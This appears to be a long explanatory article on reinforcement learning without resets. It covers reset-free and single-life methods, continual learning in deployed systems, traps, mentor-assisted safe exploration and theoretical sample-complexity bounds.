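Animals can learn about actions they didn't take by imagining the outcome, inferring it from what they can see, or generalizing from a slightly different situation. But they can't act, return to exactly the same state, and act differently. This hardly matters for the finch, because it sings nearly the same syllable over and over. It matters more when an animal makes a rare choice whose consequences it can neither see nor predict.

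Machines can also pool real outcomes in one learner. If a thousand rats each turn left once, about 600 find the cheese and 400 find a closed flap, but each rat knows only its own result. If a thousand copies of one network each turn left once and their results are pooled, the network can estimate the chance of finding the cheese at about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.015. Pooling doesn't require identical starting states, so it is a separate advantage from being able to restore a state exactly.

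Among animals, people come closest to this kind of pooling. A medical trial combines outcomes from thousands of patients, and a doctor can act on the result without having treated any of them. But this works best for knowledge that people can put into words or numbers. Parents can't pass their sense of balance on to a child, whereas a trainer can copy a trained network into a second ANYmal robot in moments.

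## Machines that learn without resets

Animals have to rely on substitutes for a second try. Researchers can find out what a machine loses without resets by taking them away from a learner that normally has them and changing little else.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tested learning without resets on a simulated ball-in-cup toy, in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. The ball can always drop out again, so nothing in the game is irreversible. But a learner that was not reset after each catch never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. Once the ball was in the cup, holding still earned the most reward, so the learner did that and got no more practice.

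### Learning to undo the task

An infant who wants to step off a kerb again first has to climb back onto it. Eysenbach and colleagues gave their learner a similar skill by adding a second policy, which is rewarded for returning the world to a typical starting state. By alternating between the two policies, the learner mastered the toy without outside resets.

The second policy also acts as a safety check. Before the main policy takes each action, the second policy's critic predicts whether the learner could still get back to the start afterwards. If a return looks too unlikely, the second policy takes over at once. In a simulated task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the learner needed about a tenth as many outside resets as usual and ended with a higher reward. In a puck-pushing task, it needed half as many resets to reach the same reward, but learned more slowly.

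*Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses when to switch between the two policies. A learner wastes time if it always continues to the goal through states it has already mastered. The paper's method scores the learner's competence in a state as γᵗ, where *t* is the number of steps it needs to reach its current goal. With γ at 0.99, a goal 10 steps away gives a score of 0.90, and one 200 steps away gives 0.13. The higher the score, the more likely the learner is to turn round early and practise in the other direction. This method outperformed earlier ones on several robot tasks.

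### How much performance drops

Having to undo the task is only part of what makes learning without resets difficult. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, lengthened the time between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000 for two simple simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that swims to a target. Both performed much worse, even though the cheetah can keep running indefinitely and has nothing to undo.

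They traced the cheetah's trouble to its critic, which learns each prediction partly from its own prediction for the next state. Without resets, these predictions form a very long chain, and errors can build up along it. Breaking the chain every 1,000 steps solved the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish, which has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

They then compared several methods on harder tasks, with resets roughly a thousand times rarer than usual. The table shows the final scores on three of these tasks, where 1 is perfect. All the learners started with a few demonstrations.

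| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on after each success | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learn to return to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Learn to seek out new states between attempts | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Learn to return to gradually harder starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A learned return can therefore fully replace outside resets on some tasks but be almost useless on others. Frequent resets kept the learner near the start and the goal. Without them, the gripper in the mug task drifted into the corners of the table, and the peg spent much of its time stuck around the box it was supposed to go into.

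Drifting did help policies cope with varied starting positions. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The policy that had learned to return to the start lost 14.3%, and the one that had practised from gradually harder states lost 2%. This is direct evidence that removing resets can change how a policy behaves as well as how fast it learns. But the evidence comes from one task, and a trainer could probably get much the same benefit by resetting the mug to random positions, as OmniReset does with its objects.

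### Why learners get stuck

In a *continuing task*, the learner's experience never divides into separate attempts, and every later reward counts. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested four standard algorithms on five such tasks without resets. They then added resets at random moments, on average once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps, and compared the best of these reset rates with no resets.

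Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its actions somewhat random. The occasional resets raised its reward, measured above what random actions earn, almost fifteenfold for a simulated swimmer and threefold for a humanoid learning to stand up. They made little difference in two robot-arm tasks, reaching a target and pushing an object, where the target or object already moved to a new place every 50 or 100 steps.

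With one of the algorithms, the humanoid stayed in nearly the same low position for long periods, although it was physically able to get out. A reset would have moved it. The swimmer, by contrast, explored too widely. As it turned, the angle of its front segment went from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, so its network kept receiving input values it had not received before.

Wan and colleagues therefore converted the angle so that it returned to the same number after a full turn. SAC's reward rose more than elevenfold, although the swimmer's body and the water hadn't changed. Resets had helped the swimmer largely by keeping its network's inputs within a familiar range. An animal's senses mostly do this already, since its head feels much the same after eight full turns as it did before turning.

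Farrahi and Mahmood looked for the cause of another failure, using a simulated arm that earned 100 points each time it reached a target. The target moved only after a success. When they removed only the resets that returned the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, SAC failed or learned far more slowly in most of ten runs. The arm often stood still or pressed against its joint limit.

To find out why, they replaced the learned critic with a random one. With a new random critic at every step, the arm kept moving and still reached targets by luck. With a single random critic kept for the whole run, it reached no targets in the second half. A critic that has stopped changing much can rate some actions much higher than others, and the policy then repeats those actions even when they don't help, unless a reset interrupts it.

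Two small changes recovered the lost performance in simulation. One limits how much the numbers inside the critic can vary. The other compares the average reward over successive periods of 100 steps and makes the actions more random whenever the reward has not risen. On a real robot arm that had to keep a ball up on a screen, the second change worked, but the first repeatedly triggered emergency stops. Each result on the real arm comes from one run. Still, the simulations show that a learner without resets can fail because of a fault in its algorithm, even when the task can be learned from one stream of experience.

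A long life also makes it harder to compare actions using the critic's estimates. If a learner earns an average of 1 point per step and discounts future rewards with γ = 0.99, the value of every state includes about 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points that do not depend on the current action. With γ = 0.999, it includes about 1,000. Errors in the critic's estimates can obscure the few points by which one action beats another. The problem is less visible in short episodes because they limit how much reward can accumulate.

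The remedy is to subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. This estimate resembles the baseline in GRPO, except that the learner computes it from its own past rewards instead of from other rollouts of the same state. Wan and colleagues found that subtracting it improved or maintained performance in all their tasks.

### Worlds that change by themselves

The arm tasks that lost little without resets suggest that a changing world can partly substitute for them. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* by changing the world but not the algorithm. In one of their simple grid worlds, the learner had to find lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. Without resets, it tended to get stuck in corners or in areas with no food. In the more changeable version, new ingredients kept growing in random places.

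| Training world | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Changes little by itself | 0% | 12% |
| Ingredients keep growing in random places | 70% | 95% |

The figures are the share of test problems the learner solved, and all tests used the original, less changeable world. Change helped more than resets, and the two together worked best. More change didn't always help, because the learner couldn't carry out a long plan when the world changed too much.

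Co-Reyes and colleagues also made the world easier at first. In a hunting task, some deer walked towards the learner. Once it had caught those, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder without anyone planning a series of lessons. This worked better than giving extra reward for partial progress, which sometimes taught the learner to collect that reward in ways that didn't help it finish the task.

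Standard test environments may therefore exaggerate how much a learner needs resets, because little happens in them unless the learner acts. In a playroom, a ball will soon roll past an infant who sits still, or an adult will pick the infant up.

### When a fall is not the end

Removing the boundaries between attempts can change what a learner treats as a failure. In another set of experiments, Wan and colleagues put simulated robots back on their feet after each fall and deducted 10 points. One learner counted only the rewards up to the fall, as in ordinary episodic training, while the other also counted what it would earn afterwards. The table shows how the policies trained with SAC did over 10,000 steps.

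| Robot | Reward per step, episodic | Reward per step, continuing | Falls, episodic | Falls, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.01 | 1.4 | 163.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 5.01 | 5.79 | 23.9 | 91.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 3.96 | 4.20 | 11.0 | 52.3 |
| Cheetah | 8.57 | 13.07 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

When the episodic learner falls, it loses everything it could have earned in the rest of the attempt, whereas the continuing learner loses 10 points and keeps going. The humanoid's 163.5 falls reduced its reward by only about 0.16 points per step, much less than it gained by moving more boldly. The cheetah is an exception, since its continuing policy was both faster and steadier.

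Farrahi and Mahmood saw an extreme version of this. A continuing learner that was supposed to hop forward repeatedly dived, fell and was put back upright, because diving was faster than hopping. Hopping returned when they deducted 500 points for each fall and removed a constant reward for staying up.

A harsher penalty does not always make a policy worse. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a fall from 1 point to 100, falls by the humanoid trained with SAC dropped from 215 to 2. Its reward before penalties stayed at 7.6 per step, so it evidently had not needed to fall to move fast. But an ant-like robot trained with a different algorithm lost a third of its reward, a result closer to that of the robots trained on infants' paths.

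These continuing learners still differ from animals in that something stands them up after every fall. Wan and colleagues also let the robots choose when to request a reset. All four algorithms then did considerably worse with the humanoid, where they had to learn to recognise when it could no longer recover.

### Finishing a task once

All these learners were preparing to do a task repeatedly. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) named a narrower problem, *single-life reinforcement learning*, in which the learner has to finish a task once, in a single long attempt. Their example is a robot that has to fetch something from a collapsed building. It may have experience of the building from before the collapse, but nobody can rescue it if it gets stuck behind rubble.

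A critic trained on earlier experience is unreliable in states absent from that experience, and may overestimate the value of some of them. The policy then steers the agent toward those states, and the agent can drift among them indefinitely.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, QWALE, pulls the learner back towards what it knows. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell states in the earlier experience from states in the present life. If it gives a state a probability *q* of coming from the earlier experience, the learner receives an extra reward:

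extra reward = −log(1 − *q*)

A state that looks unfamiliar, with a *q* of 0.1, earns 0.11 points, while one that looks familiar, with a *q* of 0.9, earns 2.30. When something new happens, the learner therefore gets more reward for returning to a familiar state than for staying where it is.

Familiarity alone would also draw the learner back to states where it used to fail. QWALE therefore gives each earlier state a weight of exp(Q − *b*) when it trains the discriminator, where Q is the old critic's rating of that state on a scale from 0 to 1 and *b* is its rating of the present state. If the present state has a rating of 0.4, an earlier state rated 0.9 gets a weight of 1.65, and one rated 0.1 gets a weight of 0.74. These weights draw the learner mostly towards familiar states closer to success than its present one.

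Each learner had one life of up to 200,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues repeated each test ten times:

| Task | What was new | SAC | SAC with a reward for novelty | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | Its starting position | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Crossing a plane | A strong side wind | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Running | Hurdles | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tidying a kitchen | Two doors to close instead of one | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

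With ten lives per test, the differences in the mug and kitchen tests could be luck, but those in the wind and hurdles tests are hard to dismiss. Curiosity helps a program that can reload a saved game, but it did not help in these tests. A learner that is already lost seems to gain more from returning to familiar states than from exploring further.

However, QWALE's earlier experience came from ordinary training with resets. QWALE shows how a learner can use that experience in a life without resets, much as the A1 robot used its experience from simulation when it was on an oily sheet. Chen and colleagues also assume that the learner can recover from every mistake, which is often untrue in collapsed buildings.

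### The case for a single stream

Some researchers think that learning from one stream is normal and that resets are the exception. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued this for years. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk based on a paper he wrote with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. The paper predicts that AI systems will move beyond human data and learn from their own interactions with the world, over long streams of experience instead of short exchanges.

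A system can learn from experience and still use resets. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said he felt vindicated by AlphaZero's success. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it relied on resets between games and in its search.

The argument for a single stream also depends on what Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed call the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents. No policy can therefore be right everywhere, and a learner does best to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. The same premise counts against simulators, since any simulator people write is tiny compared with the world. When an interviewer objected that self-driving cars had learned well in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to find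 and fix the simulator's mistakes. He would rather the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field's basic concepts rest on the assumption that learning ends. Researchers usually train a policy, stop, and score the finished policy over many fresh episodes. They argue that if a fixed policy could be the best one, the learner would have no reason to keep learning after finding it. If the world never returns to an earlier state, researchers can't sample fresh episodes to calculate the score.

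They propose judging a learner by its behaviour in the situations it actually met. For some change to its policy, such as always turning left, they define a regret:

regret = average, over all moments, of (future reward with the change − future reward without it)

The coin-tossing rat in the maze earns an average reward of 0.55, and always turning left would earn 0.6, so its regret for not always turning left is 0.05. The rat can estimate this without a reset. Because it turns left half the time, it counts the reward from each left turn twice and ignores the right turns, for an average of 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This works only if the learner keeps acting with some randomness, and the estimate becomes very noisy over long sequences. Ten left turns in a row would happen on average once in 1,024 tries, and the rat would have to count the reward from that try 1,024 times.

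Regret can also be almost zero for a learner that makes an early blunder and then copes well with the consequences, because the comparison always begins from the situation the learner is in. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure can't rank two learners, because each has met different situations.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system should keep learning after its release whenever it still receives a trustworthy reward and no policy it can reach is optimal. A program that has solved draughts can stop learning, but most systems can't, because their surroundings and their users' goals change, their own actions alter the situations they face, and new situations arise.

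In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using an algorithm that learns continually. Every match moves a driver across the city, so no two decisions start from the same state. To compare the new algorithm with the old one, Lyft switched between them over time in the same market. As with Holland's light switch, this works only if the effects of one algorithm fade before the other is switched on. Drivers completed millions more rides a year with the new algorithm, which brought in over $30 million in extra revenue.

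### A language model that learns from its users

Their other example is Cursor Tab, a language model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient on whether people accept its suggestions. The gradient estimate is accurate only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects responses and updates it again every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures don't show how well a copy trained in the same way and then frozen would have done.

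Cursor Tab can learn without returning to the same state, so it doesn't need several people to be at the same point in the same code. But this is far from learning along a single life, because one model learns from the pooled responses to about 33 million requests in a two-hour cycle. Each reward also covers just one suggestion, so the model avoids the harder problem of assigning credit across a long series of actions.

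Javed sees this dependence on many users as a weakness. He told Sequoia Capital that he wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what it learns. For now, an assistant adapts to one person mostly through the text in its context, which changes its working memory but not its parameters. Behdin and colleagues call it an open question whether a limited amount of text can support exploration and credit assignment over long use.

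### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The main technical obstacle to updating a model from one person's stream is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so an update that improves its output on the latest example can worsen its output on others. The 4,096 simulated ANYmals avoided this because every update combined data from robots on stairs, rough ground and level ground. A single robot that spends a month on grass gets only updates that suit grass. Many of the single-stream learners described above, including those that use SAC, reduce the problem by storing past experience and mixing it into later updates.

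A second problem is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. Training begins with random parameters, which give the network a variety of units to build on. Sutton's explanation is that learning gradually uses up this variety. Some units may also stop responding to any input, after which the gradient no longer changes them.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first gives each parameter its own step size, which the network also learns, so that a new example changes a few parameters a lot and leaves most almost untouched. The second, *continual backprop*, adds units with new random parameters throughout training, and ordinary learning then determines which become useful. Javed adds that developers couldn't simply apply these methods to an existing language model but would have to train a new one from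 scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

Both men have an interest in this being true, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. Their interviewers work for a venture capital firm. The two men say they hope to achieve the combined method in the next couple of years. The best support they offer for its possibility is that some patients who lose their sense of where their limbs are, and can't walk at all, learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Their brains can replace a skill that had worked for decades without losing everything else.

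The lack of resets does not itself cause either problem. A network trained with resets on one game after another could also forget the first game, and Behdin and colleagues treat both problems as faults of current networks, not of continual learning itself. But a learner with resets can go back and practise what it has forgotten, or start again with new parameters, whereas a learner with one life has to keep both its knowledge and its ability to learn.

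Stopping also has a practical advantage, because developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before they release it, while one that keeps changing may behave differently a week later. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A faulty sensor or a misleading reward can also corrupt a system that is still learning. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy becomes unsafe too as the world changes around it. They recommend constant monitoring with an older policy in reserve, which allows developers to reset the parameters in a way that no animal can.

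The experiments without resets are also too short to show how serious these problems would become over a lifetime. Wan and colleagues' simulated robots ran for three million steps, which is less than 17 hours at ANYmal's rate of 50 steps a second.

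## What one stream of experience cannot teach

When the simulated swimmer and arm failed without resets, changing their inputs or algorithms recovered much of the lost performance. There are other failures that no algorithm could prevent. Theorists have proved when several of these occur, but each proof depends on assumptions about the world and about what the learner knows at the start.

### Traps

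Suppose a learner faces two unmarked levers. One pays 1 point per step for ever and the other pays nothing for ever. Pulling either lever locks the other, and the good lever is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Over a life of *T* steps, the best possible return is *T*, but the learner can expect only

½ × *T* + ½ × 0 = *T*/2

No way of exploring improves on this, because nothing distinguishes the levers beforehand and the learner can't use what it finds out afterwards. A learner with resets, by contrast, loses at most one life to the wrong lever, and over 100 lives it can expect 99.5% of the best return.

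*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments. In one, action *a* gives 1 point each time, and action *b* leads to a state where no more points can ever be gained. In the other, the actions swap roles. Any algorithm that does well in one does badly in the other, where its loss grows in proportion to the length of its life. Kosoy calls a state that causes such a loss a *trap*.

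Most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner restarts after each attempt. Bowling and Elelimy instead define regret by judging each decision only from the situation the learner has reached, so a learner stuck with the wrong lever is counted as making no more mistakes.

This standard can even reward recklessness. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop testing its options. In some possible environment, a red button that has always been useless starts giving reward after a million steps, and an agent that had given up on the button would miss this. But if each press carries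 a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 1%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They assume that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner with a more modest aim, such as doing well in the kinds of world it is likely to meet. An animal that never investigates some dangers gives up the guarantee but may live longer.

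### Asking for help

A learner with one life can avoid traps if it already knows something about them or can get help from someone who does. In Kosoy's method, the learner can let an advisor make any decision and then see what the advisor did. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state, but may otherwise choose quite poorly.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under any one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the learner asks the advisor to act instead. With the two levers, it asks once and sees which one the advisor pulls.

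For a learner that plans about *h* steps ahead, Kosoy proves that the total loss grows no faster than *h*^¾ and that the number of requests for help grows roughly as *h*^¼. Ignoring constants, a learner with a horizon of 100 million steps would lose a million steps' worth of reward, or 1%, and ask for help 100 times. The proof assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct and that the number of states is finite.

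A finite list of states is unrealistic for an animal or a robot, which never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction, answering a question that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had left open. The learner remembers the situations in which it asked a mentor for help and what the mentor did. Before taking an action, it looks for a similar enough remembered situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

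The method relies on the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries much the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. Under this assumption and some standard ones, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the bound on requests over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 requests when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a robot that relied on this bound alone might have to ask almost all the time. To ask less often, it would need a much simpler description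 of what makes two situations alike.

A mentor also has to have learned about the traps somehow. When a parent closes the stair gate, the toddler benefits from falls that other people had or saw. A mentor can therefore help a learner avoid a fatal mistake, often because someone else has already made it.

### Two draws from the same state

Even in a world without traps, a single stream can hide information. A critic often learns by comparing its prediction for one state with the reward that follows plus its prediction for the next state. The average difference between the two is the *Bellman error*. If it is zero in every state, the critic's predictions are correct.

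The difficulty is that the learner sees only one next state at a time. Suppose that the next state has a value of 0 or 1 with equal chance, there is no immediate reward, and the critic predicts 0.5. This prediction is exactly right on average, so the Bellman error is 0. But every single observation differs from it by 0.5, and the squared difference is always 0.25. In general,

average squared difference = (Bellman error)² + variance of the outcome

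A learner that tries to minimise the squared difference therefore counts chance variation as prediction error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a start state leads with equal chance to a state that always earns 1 point or to one that always earns nothing. The correct predictions for those two states are 1 and 0, but minimising the squared differences gives 0.75 and 0.25, because moving the two predictions closer together reduces the differences caused by the random step.

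Returning to the state solves the problem. The learner draws the next state twice, using fresh random numbers for the second draw so that the two are independent, and multiplies the two differences instead of squaring one. In the example with a prediction of 0.5, the product is +0.25 when the draws agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0, as it should. The need for a second draw is called the *double sampling* problem.

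Mhammedi and colleagues' SimGolf algorithm uses this idea. It returns to each state and action on its path, draws many next states, and averages them before comparing the result with the critic's prediction. With 100 draws, the false error in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

A learner on a single stream can sometimes do without a second draw of the next state. If an action always has the same result, there is no randomness to mistake for error. For example, a language model's next state is the old text plus the token it chose. Many practical algorithms, including DQN, treat the prediction for the next state as a fixed target, which stops the learner from pulling the two predictions together. But guarantees for methods without resets usually require a critic that can accurately represent many intermediate predictions as well as the final, correct one.

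### An error that no amount of data reveals

Sutton and Barto go further and argue that the Bellman error can be impossible to learn from a stream of data, however long it is. They compare two worlds in which the learner has no choices to make and sees only the labels A and B:

- In the simpler world, A always leads to B with no reward. From B, a coin toss decides whether the learner returns to A and earns 1 point or stays at B and loses 1.
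- The other world has two kinds of B that look identical, and A leads to either with equal chance. One kind always pays 1 point and returns to A. The other always costs 1 point and leads to either kind of B with equal chance.

Both worlds produce the same stream. The learner sees an A followed by a run of Bs, loses 1 point after each B except the last, and earns 1 point after that one. In both, a run of exactly *k* Bs has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ.

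Suppose that the critic predicts 0 everywhere. In the simpler world its Bellman error is zero, because the gains and losses after B cancel. In the other world, each kind of B has a fixed result that differs from the prediction by 1 point. The learner spends a third of its time in each of the three states, so the average squared error is ⅔. Both worlds produce identical data, so the learner cannot calculate from the data which figure is correct.

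Resets would let the learner tell the two worlds apart, if they restored the hidden part of the state as well as the label. If the learner returned ten times to the same moment at B, it would get the same result every time in the world with two kinds of B, but the chance of ten identical results in the simpler world is only 1 in 512.

This limit deprives the learner of a way to check its critic, but it doesn't reduce the reward the learner can expect. The streams have the same statistics, so the hidden difference never changes the expected reward of a learner without resets. Sutton and Barto treat the result mainly as an argument against using the Bellman error as a training target.

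### When restarting at the beginning is not enough

Resets can make an enormous difference to how much experience a learner needs. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) studies a learning problem made easier in two ways. The learner receives *d* features for every state and action, and the correct value of each action is a weighted sum of those features, so it has to find only the weights. The best action in every state also beats the others by a clear margin.

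Even so, in some environments a learner that always restarts at the beginning needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with *d* or the length of an attempt, whichever is smaller. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can start from any state it chooses.

Roughly speaking, the learner in the hard environments has a huge number of buttons, and one of them is the best in almost every state. The learner gets information about which one that is only by happening to press it or by reaching the last step. Pressing any other button ends the useful part of the attempt at least half the time, so the chance of surviving 30 such presses is at most about one in a billion.

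A learner that can start from any state it names begins at the last step, where it can work out the weights directly from the rewards. A learner that can return to visited states also does well, because it can save its state after each success and try again from there after each failure. In this construction, if it avoids repeating the button it has just pressed, each wrong button still gives it at least a 1 in 6 chance of surviving the step. It therefore needs at most six tries per step on average, or about 180 to survive 30 presses, while a learner without saved states needs about a billion attempts. Go-Explore relied on the same ability to return to visited states in Montezuma's Revenge.

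*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can solve this class of problems efficiently if it can return to earlier states, which the paper compares to using save files in video games. The learner goes back only when its estimates are too uncertain, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on how many states or actions there are.

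| Where the learner can restart | Best action clearly better | No clear margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the beginning | Exponential | Exponential |
| Any state it has visited | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Any state it can name | Polynomial | Exponential |

The table gives the worst-case number of samples needed. The right-hand column shows that, without a clear margin, some environments stay hard even for a learner that can reset to any state.

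A learner with a single life could do no better in the hard environments than one that restarts at the beginning, because the first wrong button would probably end its only useful attempt. But the exponential amount of experience is required in environments that the researchers designed to be difficult, and the proof works only if the number of buttons grows exponentially with the number of features. Wang and colleagues point out that when a problem is small enough for a learner to keep a separate record for every state, the known amounts of experience required are nearly the same whether or not the learner can freely choose its starting state. A real learner's gain from that choice lies somewhere between these cases, but the theorems don't determine where.

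### What a learner needs besides resets

A learner can return to a state without knowing whether the state is worth returning to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues demonstrate this with a kind of combination lock. Suppose a learner makes 20 choices between two actions and gets a reward only if all 20 are right. If it recognises the states it passes through, it can explore them systematically and solve the lock fairly quickly. But if every visit to a state looks new, it can't tell whether it has already made a mistake, so returning to the tenth choice doesn't help much. In effect, it has to guess among about a million combinations.

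A good critic would solve this by identifying the right path. Mhammedi and colleagues show that a learner can succeed with a limited list of candidate critics, one of them correct, provided that good policies don't spread over too many really different situations. Their algorithm, SimGolf, follows the most optimistic candidate, returns to the states it reaches to draw repeated samples, and discards candidates whose predictions don't fit those samples. The number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of attempts. For the lock, a list certain to contain the right critic would be impossibly long, because any image could belong to either path.

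This is how the problems with a small hidden state and irrelevant distractions became tractable. Imagine a robot that has to open a drawer while its camera also shows traffic through a window. The traffic makes every image different. With resets, the bound on the number of attempts is roughly

*H*⁵ × *S*³ × *A*³ × log(candidates) / ε⁴

Here *H* is the number of steps, *S* the number of hidden states, *A* the number of actions and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best reward. The candidates are ways of reading the hidden state from an image. The formula does not include the number of possible images, so the traffic can vary without limit.

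"Tractable" is used loosely here. SimGolf needs few attempts by theoretical standards, but nobody knows how to do its calculations efficiently. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a method that computes efficiently when the distractions at one moment do little to help predict those at the next. Its bound contains *H*³⁶ and ε⁻²⁶, so halving the acceptable shortfall, ε, multiplies the bound by 67 million. They have not proved that these problems need resets, though they conjecture that their assumptions would not be enough for a learner that can restart only at the beginning.

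Different kinds of reset can also complement each other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider learners that know only a set of possible policies and have no candidate critics. Neither returning to visited states nor starting from places spread across the environment is enough on its own in general. For problems with a small hidden state, the two together are enough if the starting places cover the environment well. The spread of starting places provides the exploration, and repeated visits let the learner work out which images belong to the same hidden state.

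*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) measures how widely a set of policies can spread across an environment in the worst case. This measure roughly determines how many attempts a learner needs if it can return to states it has visited. A learner that can restart only from the beginning needs far more attempts for some sets of policies than the measure would suggest.

### Finding the way back without a reset

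In some worlds, a learner can make its own substitute for a reset. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire, in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993), studied machines with a finite number of states and no randomness. The learner has to work out the machine's structure by pressing buttons and seeing outputs. Unlike earlier methods, theirs doesn't need a button that returns the machine to its starting state.

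Rivest and Schapire replaced the button with a *homing sequence*, a series of actions whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Suppose that three rooms form a ring, and only room 1 is lit. A learner that doesn't know where it is notes the light, walks one room clockwise and notes the light again:

| Light before | Light after | Where the learner is now |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Room 2 |
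| Off | Off | Room 3 |
| Off | On | Room 1 |

The learner can't choose where it ends up, but whenever it gets the same pair of observations, it is in the same room. It can keep a separate record for each pair and continue the relevant experiment each time. For example, after seeing "off, off", it can try one door on one visit and another on the next, in effect comparing two branches of one state.

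The learner doesn't need to know a homing sequence in advance. It starts with a guess and extends it whenever the same outputs are followed by different results in the same test, which shows that the learner has confused two states. In a machine with *n* states, it extends the guess at most *n* − 1 times. The total work is polynomial, although the general method also needs a teacher who gives the learner a counterexample whenever its finished model is wrong.

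This result shows fairly clearly when a single life is enough. The learner must be able to reach every state of the machine from every other, which rules out traps, and the same action in the same state must always have the same effect. The three rooms also stay unchanged while the learner is elsewhere. An infant can return to the same step in the same house, but its body will have changed, and a fall from the step may go differently next time for reasons the infant can't see.

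### Policies that still need the simulator

A policy trained with resets may still need them after training. The efficient method of Mhammedi and colleagues first produces a critic that rates states but not actions. To choose an action, the learner uses the simulator to see where each one would lead, then takes the one with the best prospects. Mhammedi and colleagues call such a policy *non-executable* because it can't run without the simulator. This is a problem for a robot in a real kitchen, which can't try out five ways of lifting a pan before choosing one.

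They therefore add a final stage in which a second policy learns to imitate those choices from observations alone. This works only if one of the policies it can learn is good enough. In practice, the resulting policy can perform worse, as AlphaGo Zero's network did by a wide margin when it played without search. The method that Yin and colleagues tested on Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge doesn't need this stage, because it trains an agent that can already act on its own.

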